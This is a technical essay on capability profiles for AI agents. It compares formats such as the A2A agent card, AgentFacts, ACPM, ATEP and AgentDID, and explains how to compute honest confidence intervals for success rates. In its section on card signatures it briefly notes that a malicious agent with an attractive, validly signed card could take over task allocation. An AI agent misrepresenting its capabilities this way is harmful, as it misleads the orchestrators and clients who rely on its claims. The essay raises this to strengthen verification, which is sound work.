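# Machine-readable capability profiles for AI agents and how far they can be trusted

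## What a capability profile is for and what it must say

An AI agent is a large language model together with the software, tools and settings that let it carry out tasks, such as reading files, querying a database or sending messages. Anyone who wants to use an agent that somebody else built must first find out what it can do. A capability profile is a machine-readable record that states what an agent can do, under what conditions, and what evidence supports the claim. Its reader may be a person or an orchestrator, which is an agent or program that picks other agents and assigns them tasks.

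Suppose a firm's orchestrator has a thousand supplier invoices to enter in the accounts and can choose between two agents, A and B. It has worked with neither, and each vendor advertises 90% accuracy. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) lists the options an agent has in this position: do the work itself, delegate to a sub-agent whose capabilities it fully knows, delegate to an outside agent it already trusts, or try a new one. A profile matters most when the agent is new, because the orchestrator has no past work with it to judge by. The orchestrator also has to weigh quality against price, speed, privacy and the risk of failure. For short, low-stakes jobs, Tomašev and colleagues point out, the overhead of choosing carefully can exceed the value of the task.

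An orchestrator that chose between A and B on their vendors' descriptions would run a large risk of picking an agent that can't do the task. One such description is the agent card, the JSON file in which an agent describes itself under the Agent2Agent (A2A) protocol. In *AgentSearchBench*, Wu, Mammadli and colleagues (2026) tested how well descriptions identify capable agents. They collected 9,759 agents from public platforms, made 66,740 runs on generated tasks, and had a language model grade the results. Then they checked whether search methods that match a task against the agents' documentation would have found the agents that succeeded. Of the top five agents that the best method picked for a concrete task, 37.5% could do it. For high-level goals, the best figure was 23.1%. These figures may be a little low, since only about twenty candidates per task ever ran, and a capable agent outside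 that group would presumably count as a miss.

The vendors' 90% also depends on exactly what was tested. The harness is the program around the model that supplies tools, manages context and decides when to stop (some papers call it a scaffold). According to Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, testing an agent means testing the harness and the model together, so the vendor of agent A cannot simply quote a score that the underlying model got in a different harness. A configuration is one exact combination of model version, harness, tools, settings and budget. If one customer gives agent A a currency-conversion tool and another does not, they are using two configurations of the same product.

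A run is one attempt by one configuration at one task, here one invoice. The success rate is the share of runs that meet the task's pass criterion, such as supplier, amount, currency and due date all matching the document. Each success rate applies to a task population, which is the full range of tasks the rate is meant to cover, with their frequencies. A thousand typed invoices from domestic suppliers and a thousand phone photographs of receipts from nine countries are different populations.

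### Why one number will not do

Suppose one in ten of the firm's invoices is in a foreign currency. Agent A enters every domestic invoice correctly and gets every foreign one wrong. Agent B has a 90% chance of entering any given invoice correctly, and its errors fall on different invoices from run to run. Both agents succeed 90% of the time on these invoices, so both vendors are telling the truth.

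Agents A and B need different handling, though. Agent A makes no mistakes if the firm sends its foreign invoices elsewhere, but running it repeatedly doesn't help. Sorting the invoices doesn't help with agent B, but running it three times and taking the majority answer would raise its accuracy to about 97%, if its errors are independent.

The difference shows up in pass^k, the probability that k independent runs at the same task all succeed. For three runs, agent A still averages 90%, while agent B falls to 0.9³, or 73%. (In Anthropic's example, an agent that succeeds 75% of the time succeeds three times in a row only about 42% of the time.) *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) uses a related measure, which is (2p − 1)² averaged over tasks, where p is the success rate on a task over repeated runs. Agent A scores a perfect 1 and agent B scores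 0.64. Consistency by this measure was low for all 15 models tested.

Rabanser and colleagues also object that a success rate counts all failures alike. If agent A leaves an invoice unposted, somebody can post it in a few minutes, whereas paying a supplier twice costs money. They propose twelve metrics and leave safety out of the overall average, because an average would hide rare, severe failures.

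If both agents move to an importer where 40% of invoices are foreign, agent A drops to 60% and agent B stays at 90%. Neither agent has changed, so agent A's original 90% depended on the mix of invoices as well as on the agent.

Success rates can also change between versions of what looks like the same agent. In *Don't Blame the Large Language Model*, Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues (2026) held the model fixed and ran 35 successive releases of one coding harness, Qwen Code, on the same 50 software bugs, twice each. The share of bugs fixed ranged from 23% to 39%, with a mean of 30.5% and no significant trend. Ben Sghaier and colleagues go too far in taking the close match between the two rounds as ruling out chance. The two runs at a task disagreed 12.3% of the time. With only 100 runs per release, that much randomness alone would spread the fix rates of 35 identical releases over roughly ten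 percentage points, compared with the 16 observed. Some of the variation is probably real, but it is hard to tell which releases were better.

The change in token use is clearer. The first nine releases used about 391,000 tokens (the chunks of text a model reads and writes) per task, and the latest used nearly 668,000. Most coding agents of this kind either update themselves or prompt the user to update. Five harnesses in the same study had between 1.5 and 18 releases a week, so a profile from last month may be dozens of releases out of date.

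An agent's performance can also change noticeably while its model stays the same. In March and April 2026, users complained that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced this to three product changes: a lower default for how long the model reasons, a bug that kept discarding its earlier reasoning, and a line in the standing instructions that limited the length of its replies. Developers who used the same models directly through the API saw no effect. The length limit had passed several weeks of internal testing, but one evaluation in a broader set that Anthropic ran later showed a 3% drop.

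### The Agent Exchange proposal

In *Agent Exchange*, Yang, Wen and colleagues (2025) proposed a market designed to handle agents like these. They based it on online advertising, where an exchange auctions each advertising slot in under a tenth of a second. A user's request becomes a structured task with an objective, a domain, constraints and measurable quality requirements. In their example, the user wants a market entry strategy for renewable energy in Southeast Asia, for $15, within two hours, at a quality of 0.95. Groups of agents bid, and the exchange weighs price, quality, time and risk. This requires an estimate of how likely each bidder is to succeed. Yang and colleagues want agents to make that estimate from a "verified performance history", and they want every agent to have a standardised profile.

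They write the profile of agent i at time t as C_i(t). It covers the agent's capabilities (the kinds of input it handles, the tools it can access, its depth of reasoning) and its track record (success rates, the spread of its response times, its reliability). The profile depends on time because all of this may change as the agent takes on work and adapts. A buyer who sees a series of profiles could tell whether an agent is improving. Every profile follows a shared schema, such as a vector of scores over a common catalogue of task types, so that an orchestrator can compare agents that are built differently.

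The profile is also supposed to include confidence intervals and performance distributions. A confidence interval is a range calculated so that, if the study were repeated many times, a stated share of the resulting ranges, usually 95%, would contain the true value. A performance distribution across task types would show that agent A fails only on foreign invoices.

The time index seems wrong, or at least incomplete. An agent's behaviour usually changes because its configuration has changed, and an orchestrator cannot tell from a date alone whether that has happened since then.

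Vendors have every reason to exaggerate, so the proposal includes three checks: agents take standard benchmark tests of the capabilities they claim, other agents that have worked with them review them, and the platform compares past claims with outcomes to find systematic gaps. A benchmark made of domestic invoices would never expose agent A's failures, while a comparison with outcomes would, though only after the failures had affected a client. Peer reviewers may be rivals or business partners of the agent under review. Yang and colleagues don't specify how many test runs to use or how to compute the intervals.

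Their simulation tests something much narrower. It uses ten servers from Smithery, a public registry. The servers use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to tools, so they are bundles of tools rather than agents in the usual sense. Their listed success rates ranged from 0.9523 to 0.9997. The capability scores came from matching keywords against a short word list for each of eleven capabilities. The list for file operations was file, read, write, directory, path, move and copy. A tool's score for a capability was the share of the listed words that appeared in its description, with a minimum of 0.05, and a server's score was the average over its tools.

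For example, a server whose only tool has "read" and "file" in its description scores 2/7, or 0.29, for file operations. Adding nine unrelated tools lowers the score to 0.07, although the server handles files just as well as before.

The simulation then calculated the chosen agent's chance of success by taking its listed success rate, adding noise, multiplying by a factor for difficulty and capping the result at 0.95. The keyword score did not affect this chance and only added a small bonus to the quality of successful work. On the easier subtasks (a complexity coefficient of 2 or less), all ten agents hit the cap before noise, so their chances of success were the same apart from noise.

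Yang and colleagues compared five ways of allocating tasks over 1,350 trials. Average quality was 0.929 for random choice, 0.934 for the auction, and 0.939 for the two best methods, one that minimised cost and one that maximised the keyword score. They report that the auction's lead over random choice was significant, with an effect size of 0.42 standard deviations. That is hard to reconcile with their averages, which differ by 0.005 with standard deviations of 0.06 to 0.07, giving an effect size of about 0.08.

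Profiles therefore made little difference in this simulation, and the set-up gave them little chance to. The simulation also assumed honest reporting, perfect information and fixed capabilities, which removed most of the problems the proposal was meant to solve, such as inflated claims and outdated profiles. The simulated profiles had no confidence intervals, so the results don't show whether intervals would improve an orchestrator's choices. Nor do they show whether the three checks would catch an inflated claim. Yang and colleagues acknowledge these limits and claim theoretical viability, not readiness for production.

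### Six things a profile must contain

A profile should include six items, based on the ways "90% accurate" could mislead the orchestrator. The entries below show what an honest profile of agent A might look like, with invented figures.

| Item | Entry for agent A |
|---|---|
| Claim | Enters an invoice in the ledger with supplier, amount, currency and due date all correct |
| Conditions | Named model version and harness release; text reader and ledger access, no currency tool; at most two minutes and $0.10 per invoice; typed invoices, one in ten foreign |
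| Evidence | 400 invoices drawn at random from one client's ledger, one run each; 360 of 360 domestic and 0 of 40 foreign passed |
| Uncertainty | 95% confidence intervals: 87% to 93% overall, 99% to 100% domestic, 0% to 9% foreign |
| Date and version | Tested 14 March 2026; void if the model, harness, instructions or tools change |
| Who checked it | The vendor ran the test; nobody has repeated it |

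The closest published parallel comes from banking. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) focuses mainly on whether an agent stays within set limits, and less on how skilled it is. The paper is a working draft and its scheme is still a proposal, but much of its structure also applies to capability profiles.

The claim has to be something a test could prove wrong, like the entry in the table. "Processes invoices" is too vague for that. Hsu and colleagues ask for a bounded, falsifiable claim that states the agent's level of autonomy, its domain, the actions it may and may not take, and the controls around it. They also call for floors, which are pass-or-fail conditions that can block a profile no matter how good the average is. For an invoice agent, a natural floor would be never paying the same bill twice.

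A profile's conditions cover both the agent's configuration and the task population. Hsu and colleagues tie each profile to a single deployment, including the credentials the agent holds, because the same product poses a different risk with read-only access than with access to live systems. This makes the profile accurate, but it also means that a vendor's profile never quite fits a new customer, whose tools and tasks will differ. Hsu and colleagues allow vendor assessments only as supporting evidence. An orchestrator choosing an unfamiliar agent is always a new customer, so an open market would probably have to accept less specific profiles, and the orchestrator would then need to know which differences between deployments matter.

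As evidence, the profile needs counts and a description of how the tasks were chosen, broken down by task type where the results differ. Hsu and colleagues would also label the important fields by origin: measured, read from the configuration, taken from a document, vouched for by the owner, or absent. Their list of minimum contents omits statistical uncertainty, which Yang and colleagues rightly include. Nine successes in ten runs and 900 in 1,000 are both 90%, but the smaller test is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 56% to nearly 100%. This interval covers only chance variation in sampling from one population, so it doesn't protect the importer against other sources of error.

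The orchestrator can use the date to see how old the result is and the version to check whether the agent is still the one that was tested. Hsu and colleagues also require a machine-readable list of the changes that void the profile or call for a partial retest. If Claude Code had carried such a profile in March 2026, the new default for reasoning effort should have voided it or triggered a partial retest.

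Hsu and colleagues distinguish three levels of profile, according to who, if anyone, has tested the agent. The institution compiles an asserted profile from its own documents and settings, without running any tests. For a validated profile, the institution tests its own agent, and for a verified profile, a qualified independent assessor runs the tests. Some agent registries also collect ratings from past clients, which are a different kind of check. Even a verified profile does not establish how an agent compares with any other system, because each agent is tested in its own environment. To show that one agent is better than another, an independent assessor would have to run both in a shared reference environment, on hidden scenarios that change over time. Hsu and colleagues say the technical groundwork for this still needs to be done.

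## What existing formats let an agent state

An orchestrator can compare agents A and B only on what their vendors can express in a file it can read. Several organisations and individuals have published formats for these files. None of the main formats has fields for all six items a profile needs, and the most widely supported one has no field for measured performance.

Machine-readable capability profiles are older than language models. Around 2000, the Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA), a standards body for software agents, specified a directory in which agents registered the services they offered. The directory did not guarantee that the entries were accurate. OWL-S, which a group of researchers submitted to the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) in 2004, described a web service by its inputs, outputs, preconditions and effects, in a formal language that programs could reason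 over. It allowed a quality rating but did not specify how to measure it. Model cards, which Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed in 2019, are short documents for human readers that report a model's intended uses and its test results, broken down by group and condition. Today's agent formats mostly resemble FIPA's entries, listing what service an agent offers and where to reach it.

### The A2A agent card

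Google released A2A in April 2025 and gave it to the Linux Foundation two months later. Version 1.0 was frozen on 12 March 2026, according to *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026). In August the project moved to the Agentic AI Foundation, which also hosts MCP. *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (Linux Foundation, 2026) reported more than 150 supporting organisations, though this figure doesn't show how many agents publish a card.

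An agent publishes its card at a fixed address on its own domain, so a client can read it before making contact. The schema in Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1* has eight required fields and six optional ones. Agent A's card might look like this:

| Field | Required | Entry for agent A |
|---|---|---|
| name | Yes | Agent A |
| description | Yes | Enters supplier invoices in the accounts |
| supportedInterfaces | Yes | Addresses where clients can reach it, in order of preference |
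| version | Yes | 2.3.1 |
| capabilities | Yes | Can stream replies; no notifications; no extensions |
| defaultInputModes | Yes | PDF, JPEG |
| defaultOutputModes | Yes | JSON |
| skills | Yes | One skill, "Invoice entry" |
| provider | No | The vendor's name and website |
| securitySchemes | No | Login methods that the agent accepts |
| securityRequirements | No | Which of those methods a client must use |
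| signatures | No | The vendor's digital signature |
| documentationUrl | No | Link to the manual |
| iconUrl | No | Link to a logo |

Despite its name, the "capabilities" field covers protocol features, such as streaming. The "skills" field lists what the agent can do for a client. Each skill must have an identifier, a name, a description and tags, and may include example requests. The vendor writes all of these freely. Agents A and B could publish identical skill entries, and an orchestrator could not tell from those entries which agent fails on foreign invoices.

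The wording about skills has become more cautious. An older version of the schema, in Google Cloud's *AgentCard*, defined a skill as something the agent is "highly likely to succeed at" and stated that clients should be confident the agent could do it reliably. Version 1.0 drops "highly" and describes skills as "largely a descriptive concept". Neither version specifies a success rate, and 90% would satisfy both.

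Skills also have no shared definitions. One vendor's "invoice entry" may include matching the invoice to a purchase order, while another's does not. Ghumare notes that the client has to use a language model to choose a skill for its task, or keep its own routing table. The Open Agentic Schema Framework, a separate open-source project, addresses this with a common taxonomy of skills.

A card does not identify the configuration either. The version number comes closest, but the vendor chooses it, and the schema doesn't require a new one when the underlying model changes. This gap follows from A2A's design, which treats the other agent as opaque. A client sees the card, a task ID and the task's progress, but not the agent's model, tools or memory.

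Vendors may have good reasons to keep such details secret, but they could still publish a fingerprint of the configuration, a short code that changes whenever any part of the configuration does. An orchestrator couldn't reconstruct the configuration from the code, but it could check whether the code still matched the one on the test report. It would have to rely on the vendor to report the code honestly, unless the code was verified using special hardware or cryptography.

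### What a signature on the card proves

To sign a card, a vendor first puts it in a canonical form, with the fields in a fixed order and no spare whitespace, so that two copies with the same content are identical byte for byte. The vendor signs that text with a private key and adds the signature to the card. The client removes the signature, puts the rest in the same canonical form and uses the vendor's public key to check the signature against it. If anyone has changed the content since the vendor signed it, the check fails.

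Signing an agent's card and checking the signature are both optional. According to AG2's *Card Signing*, part of the documentation for an open-source agent framework, a signature is meant to stop anyone from altering a card to redirect calls to another host, remove a login requirement or advertise capabilities the agent lacks.

A valid signature shows that whoever holds the private key signed this exact card. To identify the signer, the client needs a public key that it already associates with the vendor. Otherwise, a forger could sign a fake card with its own key and include a link to the matching public key, and the check would pass. With the right key, the client still has to decide whether to trust the vendor.

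The signature doesn't show whether the claims are true. Agent A's vendor can validly sign a card that lists invoice entry in any currency, even if the agent gets foreign-currency invoices wrong. *AgentDID* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis by the security firm Trustwave SpiderLabs, according to which a malicious agent with an attractive card could take over task allocation without faking its identity.

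Signing helps keep vendors honest in one way, because a vendor cannot easily deny a signed claim later. A card can hold several signatures, so an auditor could add its own. But A2A defines no way to record which claims the auditor tested, so a client might trust the auditor's signature far more than it should.

### Credentials from third parties

*Beyond DNS* (Raskar, Chari and colleagues, 2025) describes AgentFacts, a format designed to let parties other than the vendor vouch for claims about an agent. It builds on verifiable credentials, a W3C format in which an issuer signs statements about a subject. The issuer may be a company, an industry consortium or a certification authority. Clients choose which issuers to accept and can require at least two independent audits.

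An issuer can also revoke a credential by adding it to a published list that clients check before relying on a claim. Raskar and colleagues aim for revocation to take effect in under a second. This would suit capability profiles well, because a change of model could void a profile immediately. But the issuer first has to learn about the change, and the vendor, who knows about it, has little reason to report it.

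The published example falls well short of the design. It describes a translation agent from Salesforce and gives a performance score of 4.8, the date of the last audit, the auditor's name and a link to the audit record. It omits the scale of the score, the kind of text translated and the number of trials. It also includes an error rate of 0.003, but this is listed with the monitoring data, next to availability, so it presumably counts failed requests rather than bad translations.

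The example certificate names Salesforce, the agent's own provider, as its issuer and is valid for a year. Even at the slowest release rate that Ben Sghaier and colleagues found among coding harnesses, there would be about 78 new releases in that time. A hash of the agent's software components would help identify the configuration. Raskar and colleagues list such a hash among the advantages of AgentFacts, but their full schema has no field for it.

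The capability credential in AgentDID comes closer to reporting a measured result. The issuer runs a standard benchmark on the agent and signs the outcome. In the example that Xu and colleagues give, the agent scored 0.785 out of 1 on AgentBench, a collection of test environments for agents. The credential also includes the benchmark's version, a link to the full report and a fingerprint of the dataset. (The visible part of that fingerprint matches the one for an empty file, so it is evidently a placeholder.)

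The example also includes four sub-scores, from 0.68 for working in an operating system to 0.89 for lateral-thinking puzzles, and the overall score of 0.785 is their unweighted average. An orchestrator that needs an agent to tidy up a server could use the 0.68. The example doesn't include a confidence interval, the number of runs, the model or the harness. Other AgentDID credentials can list the model and the tools, but a client would have to work out for itself whether the score came from that combination.

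Xu and colleagues prove that a dishonest agent has only a negligible chance of passing off a forged credential. Their proof assumes that the issuer does its job, so a client can confirm which issuer signed the 0.785 score but not that the issuer ran the benchmark properly. The client can also send a short probe before handing over a task, such as asking the agent to summarise a text, look up the date and compute a hash. Agent A would pass this probe even though it would get every foreign invoice wrong.

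*AI Catalog*, a draft format for lists of agents, tool servers and datasets, is a lighter option because it lets a publisher attach attestations to an existing A2A card without changing the card. Attestations are signed statements or reports about a fact that somebody has checked. Each has a type, a link to a document and, optionally, a fingerprint of that document. The example types are compliance audits, such as SOC 2 for information security, but the type is free text, so the document could also be a benchmark report. The agent's success rate might then appear only in the text of a PDF, where software could not easily read it.

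### Two proposals by individuals

Two Internet-Drafts from 2026, each by a single author, go beyond the A2A card in different ways. Anyone can submit an Internet-Draft to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical standards. A draft expires after six months at most, and its publication doesn't mean the IETF has endorsed it.

The June draft of *Agent Capability and Profile Model (ACPM)* (van Bussel, 2026) proposes a common format for describing agents, platforms, tools and models. A vendor lists each capability with one of four support levels: native, emulated (through a workaround), partial or none. An explicit "none" means the feature is missing, whereas a capability that isn't listed may be one that nobody has assessed. The suggested identifiers name technical features, such as "tool.mcp" for MCP support, so a task like invoice entry would need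 a new identifier.

The support levels would work rather well for agent A. Its vendor could declare partial support for invoice entry and add the note "domestic invoices only", which would help an orchestrator more than "90%" does. Agent B is harder to describe because it handles every kind of invoice but fails at random. "Native" would hide its errors, and "partial" would wrongly suggest that it can't handle some kinds of invoice.

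ACPM also has five trust levels:

- **Untrusted:** nobody has verified any claim.
- **Sandboxed:** the agent runs in some kind of isolation, but its claims are otherwise unverified.
- **Verified:** somebody has checked the claims, and that may be the vendor itself.
- **Attested:** a named issuer has produced a dated attestation that clients can look up.
- **Enterprise:** as for attested, with an organisation that is accountable for the agent.

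"Verified" in Van Bussel's draft can mean the opposite of what it means to Hsu and colleagues, who reserve the word for tests by an independent assessor. An orchestrator that accepted any "verified" agent would treat the two as equal. A vendor can also declare the highest level without any evidence. Van Bussel acknowledges this, making "claims, not contracts" the first design principle, and advises clients to follow the link to the evidence and to treat any profile without a signature they can check as untrusted, whatever its declared level.

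The performance figures in ACPM are uptime and response time. A vendor may enter either what it promises or what it has observed, and the format doesn't record which, as van Bussel acknowledges. A client may be entitled to compensation if the vendor promised 99.9% uptime and fell short, but not if the vendor only reported 99.9% for the past year and then had a worse month. ACPM has no field for how often the agent gets its work right.

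Van Bussel compares ACPM with MCP server cards, which the MCP project listed as planned in its March 2026 roadmap. A server card would let a registry read what a tool server offers without connecting to it. It would describe the tools but not how well an agent uses them, and it isn't designed to include costs, service levels or evidence for trust.

*ATEP* (Stone, 2026) builds an agent's record from its past work rather than from vendors' promises. A marketplace logs every session (one piece of work by the agent) and computes a "passport" with the number of sessions, the number that succeeded, their cost, and the websites and types of action involved. The agent in Stone's example succeeded in 119 of 127 sessions, a rate of 0.937. ATEP has no field for a confidence interval, but these counts give one of about 88% to 97%, if the sessions are independent and a fair sample of the agent's work.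 Some other systems, such as ERC-8004 on the Ethereum blockchain, collect feedback from clients.

A session normally counts as a success if it ends with the status "completed". Agent A makes the wrong entries for foreign invoices but still completes them, so its success rate could be 100%. Stone has a better rule for work that clients pay for through escrow. The session succeeds if the agent receives the money and fails if the client gets a refund. This rule catches an error only if the client notices it before the money is released.

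The trust tiers in ATEP are badly designed because they depend on how many sessions an agent has had, not on how those sessions went. An agent becomes "basic" after 10 sessions, "verified" after 50 if it also has a cryptographic key, and "trusted" after 200 if it also passes a manual review. If these rules are taken literally, an agent that has a key but failed all of its first 50 sessions would be "verified" and, under the default permissions, could fill in login forms. Agents never lose a tier automatically.

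ATEP has badges that depend on an agent's success rate, but the published algorithm uses the rate over the agent's whole life, and the passport doesn't name a model or harness. An agent that succeeds 1,000 times, switches to a new model and then fails 100 times in a row still has a lifetime rate of 91%, so it keeps its 90% badge.

The signature also has a flaw. Stone specifies HMAC, which uses the same secret key for signing and checking, yet tells other platforms to check passports against the issuer's published key. If the issuer published that key, anyone could forge a passport. Platforms can avoid this by wrapping the passport in a verifiable credential with an ordinary public-key signature, which Stone allows but doesn't require.

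### Which formats could hold a measured success rate

The table compares the formats on the six items, counting only fields that their published schemas or examples define.

| Format and status | Claim | Conditions | Evidence | Uncertainty | Date and version | Who checked it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A2A card 1.0 (in production use) | Free text | Input and output types only | None | None | Version only | Nobody; the publisher can sign |
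| AgentFacts (research proposal) | Free text, languages, time limits | No model, harness or task mix | Score without a scale; link to audit | None | Both, with expiry date | Named auditor and issuer |
| ACPM (individual's draft) | Feature and support level | Models and tool protocols; no task mix | Link to evidence | None | Both, with expiry date | Self-declared level; issuer optional |
| ATEP (individual's draft) | Actions and websites so far | None | Session counts | Can be worked out from the counts | Date only | The marketplace |
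| AgentDID credential (research prototype) | Benchmark scores | Benchmark version and dataset | Scores and link to report | None | Validity period; benchmark version | The issuer that ran the test |

The formats that record results have the least institutional backing. A2A is supported by a foundation and the large cloud providers, while ACPM and ATEP each have one author, and the version of ATEP described here expired in September 2026. Xu and colleagues did build AgentDID and tried it on an Ethereum test network. They measured things like speed, cost and credential size, which don't show whether the scores would help anyone choose an agent.

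Suppose agent A's vendor tests it on 320 invoices drawn at random from an importer's files, of which 96 turn out to be foreign. Agent A enters the 224 domestic invoices correctly and gets the rest wrong. The vendor wants to report a success rate of 0.70, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.65 to 0.75, on this task population and with this configuration. It could do so in an A2A card today, by adding an extension like this invented one to the "capabilities" field:

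```json
{
  "uri": "urn:example:measured-success:v1",
  "description": "Success rate on a stated task population",
  "required": false,
  "params": {
    "skill": "invoice-entry",
    "rate": 0.70,
    "interval95": [0.65, 0.75],
    "runs": 320,
    "byType": {"domestic": [224, 224], "foreign": [0, 96]},
    "taskPopulation": "typed invoices, one importer, random sample",
    "configuration": "fingerprint of model, harness, tools, settings",
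    "testedOn": "2026-03-14",
    "testedBy": "vendor"
  }
}
```

The "params" field accepts any structured data, and the card's signature would cover it. But A2A has no agreed extension for this purpose. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* lets clients choose which extensions to use, and an orchestrator unfamiliar with such an extension would ignore it and read the free text instead.

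The other formats could also hold the figures. An AgentDID credential would need the fewest additions, namely the interval, the number of runs and the configuration. AgentFacts could include the figures under its evaluations, because Raskar and colleagues designed the schema to be extended. In ACPM, they would have to go in one reserved area at the top level of the file, because the format forbids unknown fields anywhere else. In ATEP, the marketplace could create a custom badge with the figures as its evidence, but the public version of the passport omits badge evidence, so a new client would never see the figures.

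None of these formats has an agreed meaning for its entries. Two vendors who both write "typed invoices, 30% foreign" may have sampled very different invoices, and a program that compares their scores of 0.70 and 0.75 would not detect this. A dataset fingerprint like AgentDID's would let an orchestrator confirm that two agents took the same test, but the orchestrator would still have to find out whether the invoices in the test resemble its own.

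## The statistics of a reported success rate

The invented A2A extension for agent A gave a success rate of 0.70 and a 95% confidence interval of 0.65 to 0.75, from one run on each of 320 invoices. The interval is easy to compute when each task is run only once. But a vendor must run each task several times to measure the agent's consistency, and the usual formula, which treats all runs as independent, can then give an interval two or three times too narrow.

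Agents A and B have also been simpler than real agents. Agent A was always right or always wrong on a given invoice, and agent B had the same chance of success on every invoice. From here on, suppose agent A gets a given domestic invoice right 93% of the time and a given foreign one 17% of the time. Agent A's success rate for an importer with 30% foreign invoices is still 0.70.

### Tasks vary and so do runs

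*A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) models a test as two random draws. The evaluator first draws a task from the task population. The agent then attempts the task and succeeds with some true probability ρ, which is specific to that task and stays fixed as long as the configuration and the grader do.

The distribution of ρ over the population is the agent's capability distribution. Its mean, μ, is the success rate a profile should report. Its variance, τ², measures how much the agent's chance of success varies from task to task. For agent A, ρ is 0.23 above the mean for 70% of invoices and 0.53 below it for the other 30%, so τ² = 0.7 × 0.23² + 0.3 × 0.53², or about 0.12.

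Now suppose the vendor tests M tasks with N runs each and averages everything. The variance of that average has two parts:

1. **Runs.** On a single task, the share of N independent runs that succeed has variance ρ(1 − ρ)/N. This is zero if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and largest if its chances are even. Averaging over M tasks divides it by M, so the expected contribution is E[ρ(1 − ρ)]/(NM), where E means the average over the population.
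2. **Tasks.** Even if the vendor knew every ρ exactly, another set of M tasks would have a different average. This contributes τ²/M.

By the law of total variance, the two parts add up:

Var = (τ² + E[ρ(1 − ρ)]/N) / M

For agent A, E[ρ(1 − ρ)] is about 0.09. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the average, and the standard error is the square root of the variance. With 200 invoices, this gives:

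| Runs per invoice | Variance | 95% interval around 70% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.12 + 0.09)/200 | ±6.4 points |
| 5 | (0.12 + 0.018)/200 | ±5.1 points |
| Unlimited | 0.12/200 | ±4.8 points |

Five times as many runs narrow the interval by only 1.3 points, and further runs can narrow it by at most another 0.3 points.

With one run per task, the two parts always add up to μ(1 − μ), here 0.21, because each run either passes or fails. A single-run test therefore can't distinguish this agent A from the all-or-nothing version or from an agent with a 70% chance on every invoice, since it gives ±6.4 for all three.

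A vendor can get the interval right without estimating τ² by averaging the runs for each invoice, taking the standard deviation of the 200 averages and dividing it by √200. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends this method for language models and derives the same split of the variance that Milletarì and Kundu apply to agents.

The common mistake is to treat 200 invoices with five runs each as 1,000 independent results. For agent A, this gives ±2.8 points instead of ±5.1. Milletarì and Kundu show the same error in a simulation with 20 tasks and 20 runs each. The average is 0.4825 either way, but the standard error is 0.073 when runs are grouped by task and 0.025 when they are treated as independent. The false standard error keeps shrinking as runs are added, even though there are still only 20 tasks. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) make this error in *Stochasticity in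 Agentic Evaluations* when they recommend a confidence interval that divides by the total number of runs, but their later formula for planning a test correctly keeps the two sources of variance separate.

### The same 200 invoices or 200 new ones

If only these 200 invoices matter, the choice of tasks adds no error and τ² drops out. The variance is then 0.09/(5 × 200), which gives an interval of ±1.9 points with five runs per invoice. The vendor can make this interval as narrow as it likes by adding runs.

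The ±1.9 is how much the success rate could vary if the same agent processed the same 200 invoices again, so it suits a vendor checking whether an update has broken anything in its standing test set. An orchestrator has new invoices and needs the ±5.1, which covers variation across other sets of 200 invoices from the same importer. The pooled figure of ±2.8 is wrong for both purposes.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) uses the same distinction in its report AI 800-3, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026). It calls the success rate on a fixed set of questions "benchmark accuracy" and the rate on all similar questions "generalized accuracy". Keller and colleagues tested 22 language models on three benchmarks. According to NIST's summary, *New Report*, two models may differ significantly in benchmark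 accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. The simple formula, which divides the standard deviation of the results by the square root of the number of questions, is valid for generalized accuracy but gives needlessly wide intervals for benchmark accuracy.

Keller and colleagues also try generalized linear mixed models, a standard tool in other fields. Such a model estimates both the difficulty of each question and the capability of each language model. If its additional assumptions hold, the intervals for generalized accuracy become narrower. It can also separate differences between questions from inconsistency on the same question. A group of language models averaged roughly 83% on two sets of reasoning problems, one about tables and one about logical fallacies, but the sets differed in much the same way as agents A and B. The language models answered a given table question more consistently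 than a given fallacy question, and their results varied more from one table question to the next.

Profiles should state which rate an interval describes, because even specialists can leave this unclear. Milletarì and Kundu compare a language model before and after further training, on 104 tasks from a bank's internal support desk with 20 runs each. They report success rates of 47.9% before and 62.4% after, with standard errors of 3.0 and 3.4 points, and a gap of 14.5 points with a standard error of 1.2. The standard errors on the two rates include uncertainty from the choice of tasks. The standard error on the gap is almost exactly what randomness between runs would produce on its own, as it is in the other four business areas they tested. It therefore seems to apply only to the fixed benchmark, though the same table gives all three errors the same label. The gap would be less certain on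 new tasks, because training affected tasks differently, improving results on 69 of the 104 and worsening them on 28.

### How to spend a fixed number of runs

Mustahsan and colleagues show that, for a fixed number of runs, it is best to use as many tasks as possible. If agent A's vendor can afford 1,000 runs, one run on each of 1,000 invoices gives ±2.8 points, compared with ±5.1 for five runs on each of 200. The ±2.8 is valid here because the results are independent. This comparison assumes that extra tasks are free. A firm with a ledger of old invoices has thousands of tasks with known answers, but a vendor that pays lawyers to write and grade test cases may find extra runs much cheaper than extra tasks.

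If the vendor knows that 30% of the importer's invoices are foreign, it could also fix the mix by drawing exactly 140 domestic and 60 foreign ones. Agent A has the same chance of success on every invoice of a given type, so this removes the task part of the variance, and a single run on each invoice gives ±4.2 points. That margin is narrower than unlimited runs would give on a sample drawn without regard to type. Real invoices differ within each type too, so the gain would be smaller in practice.

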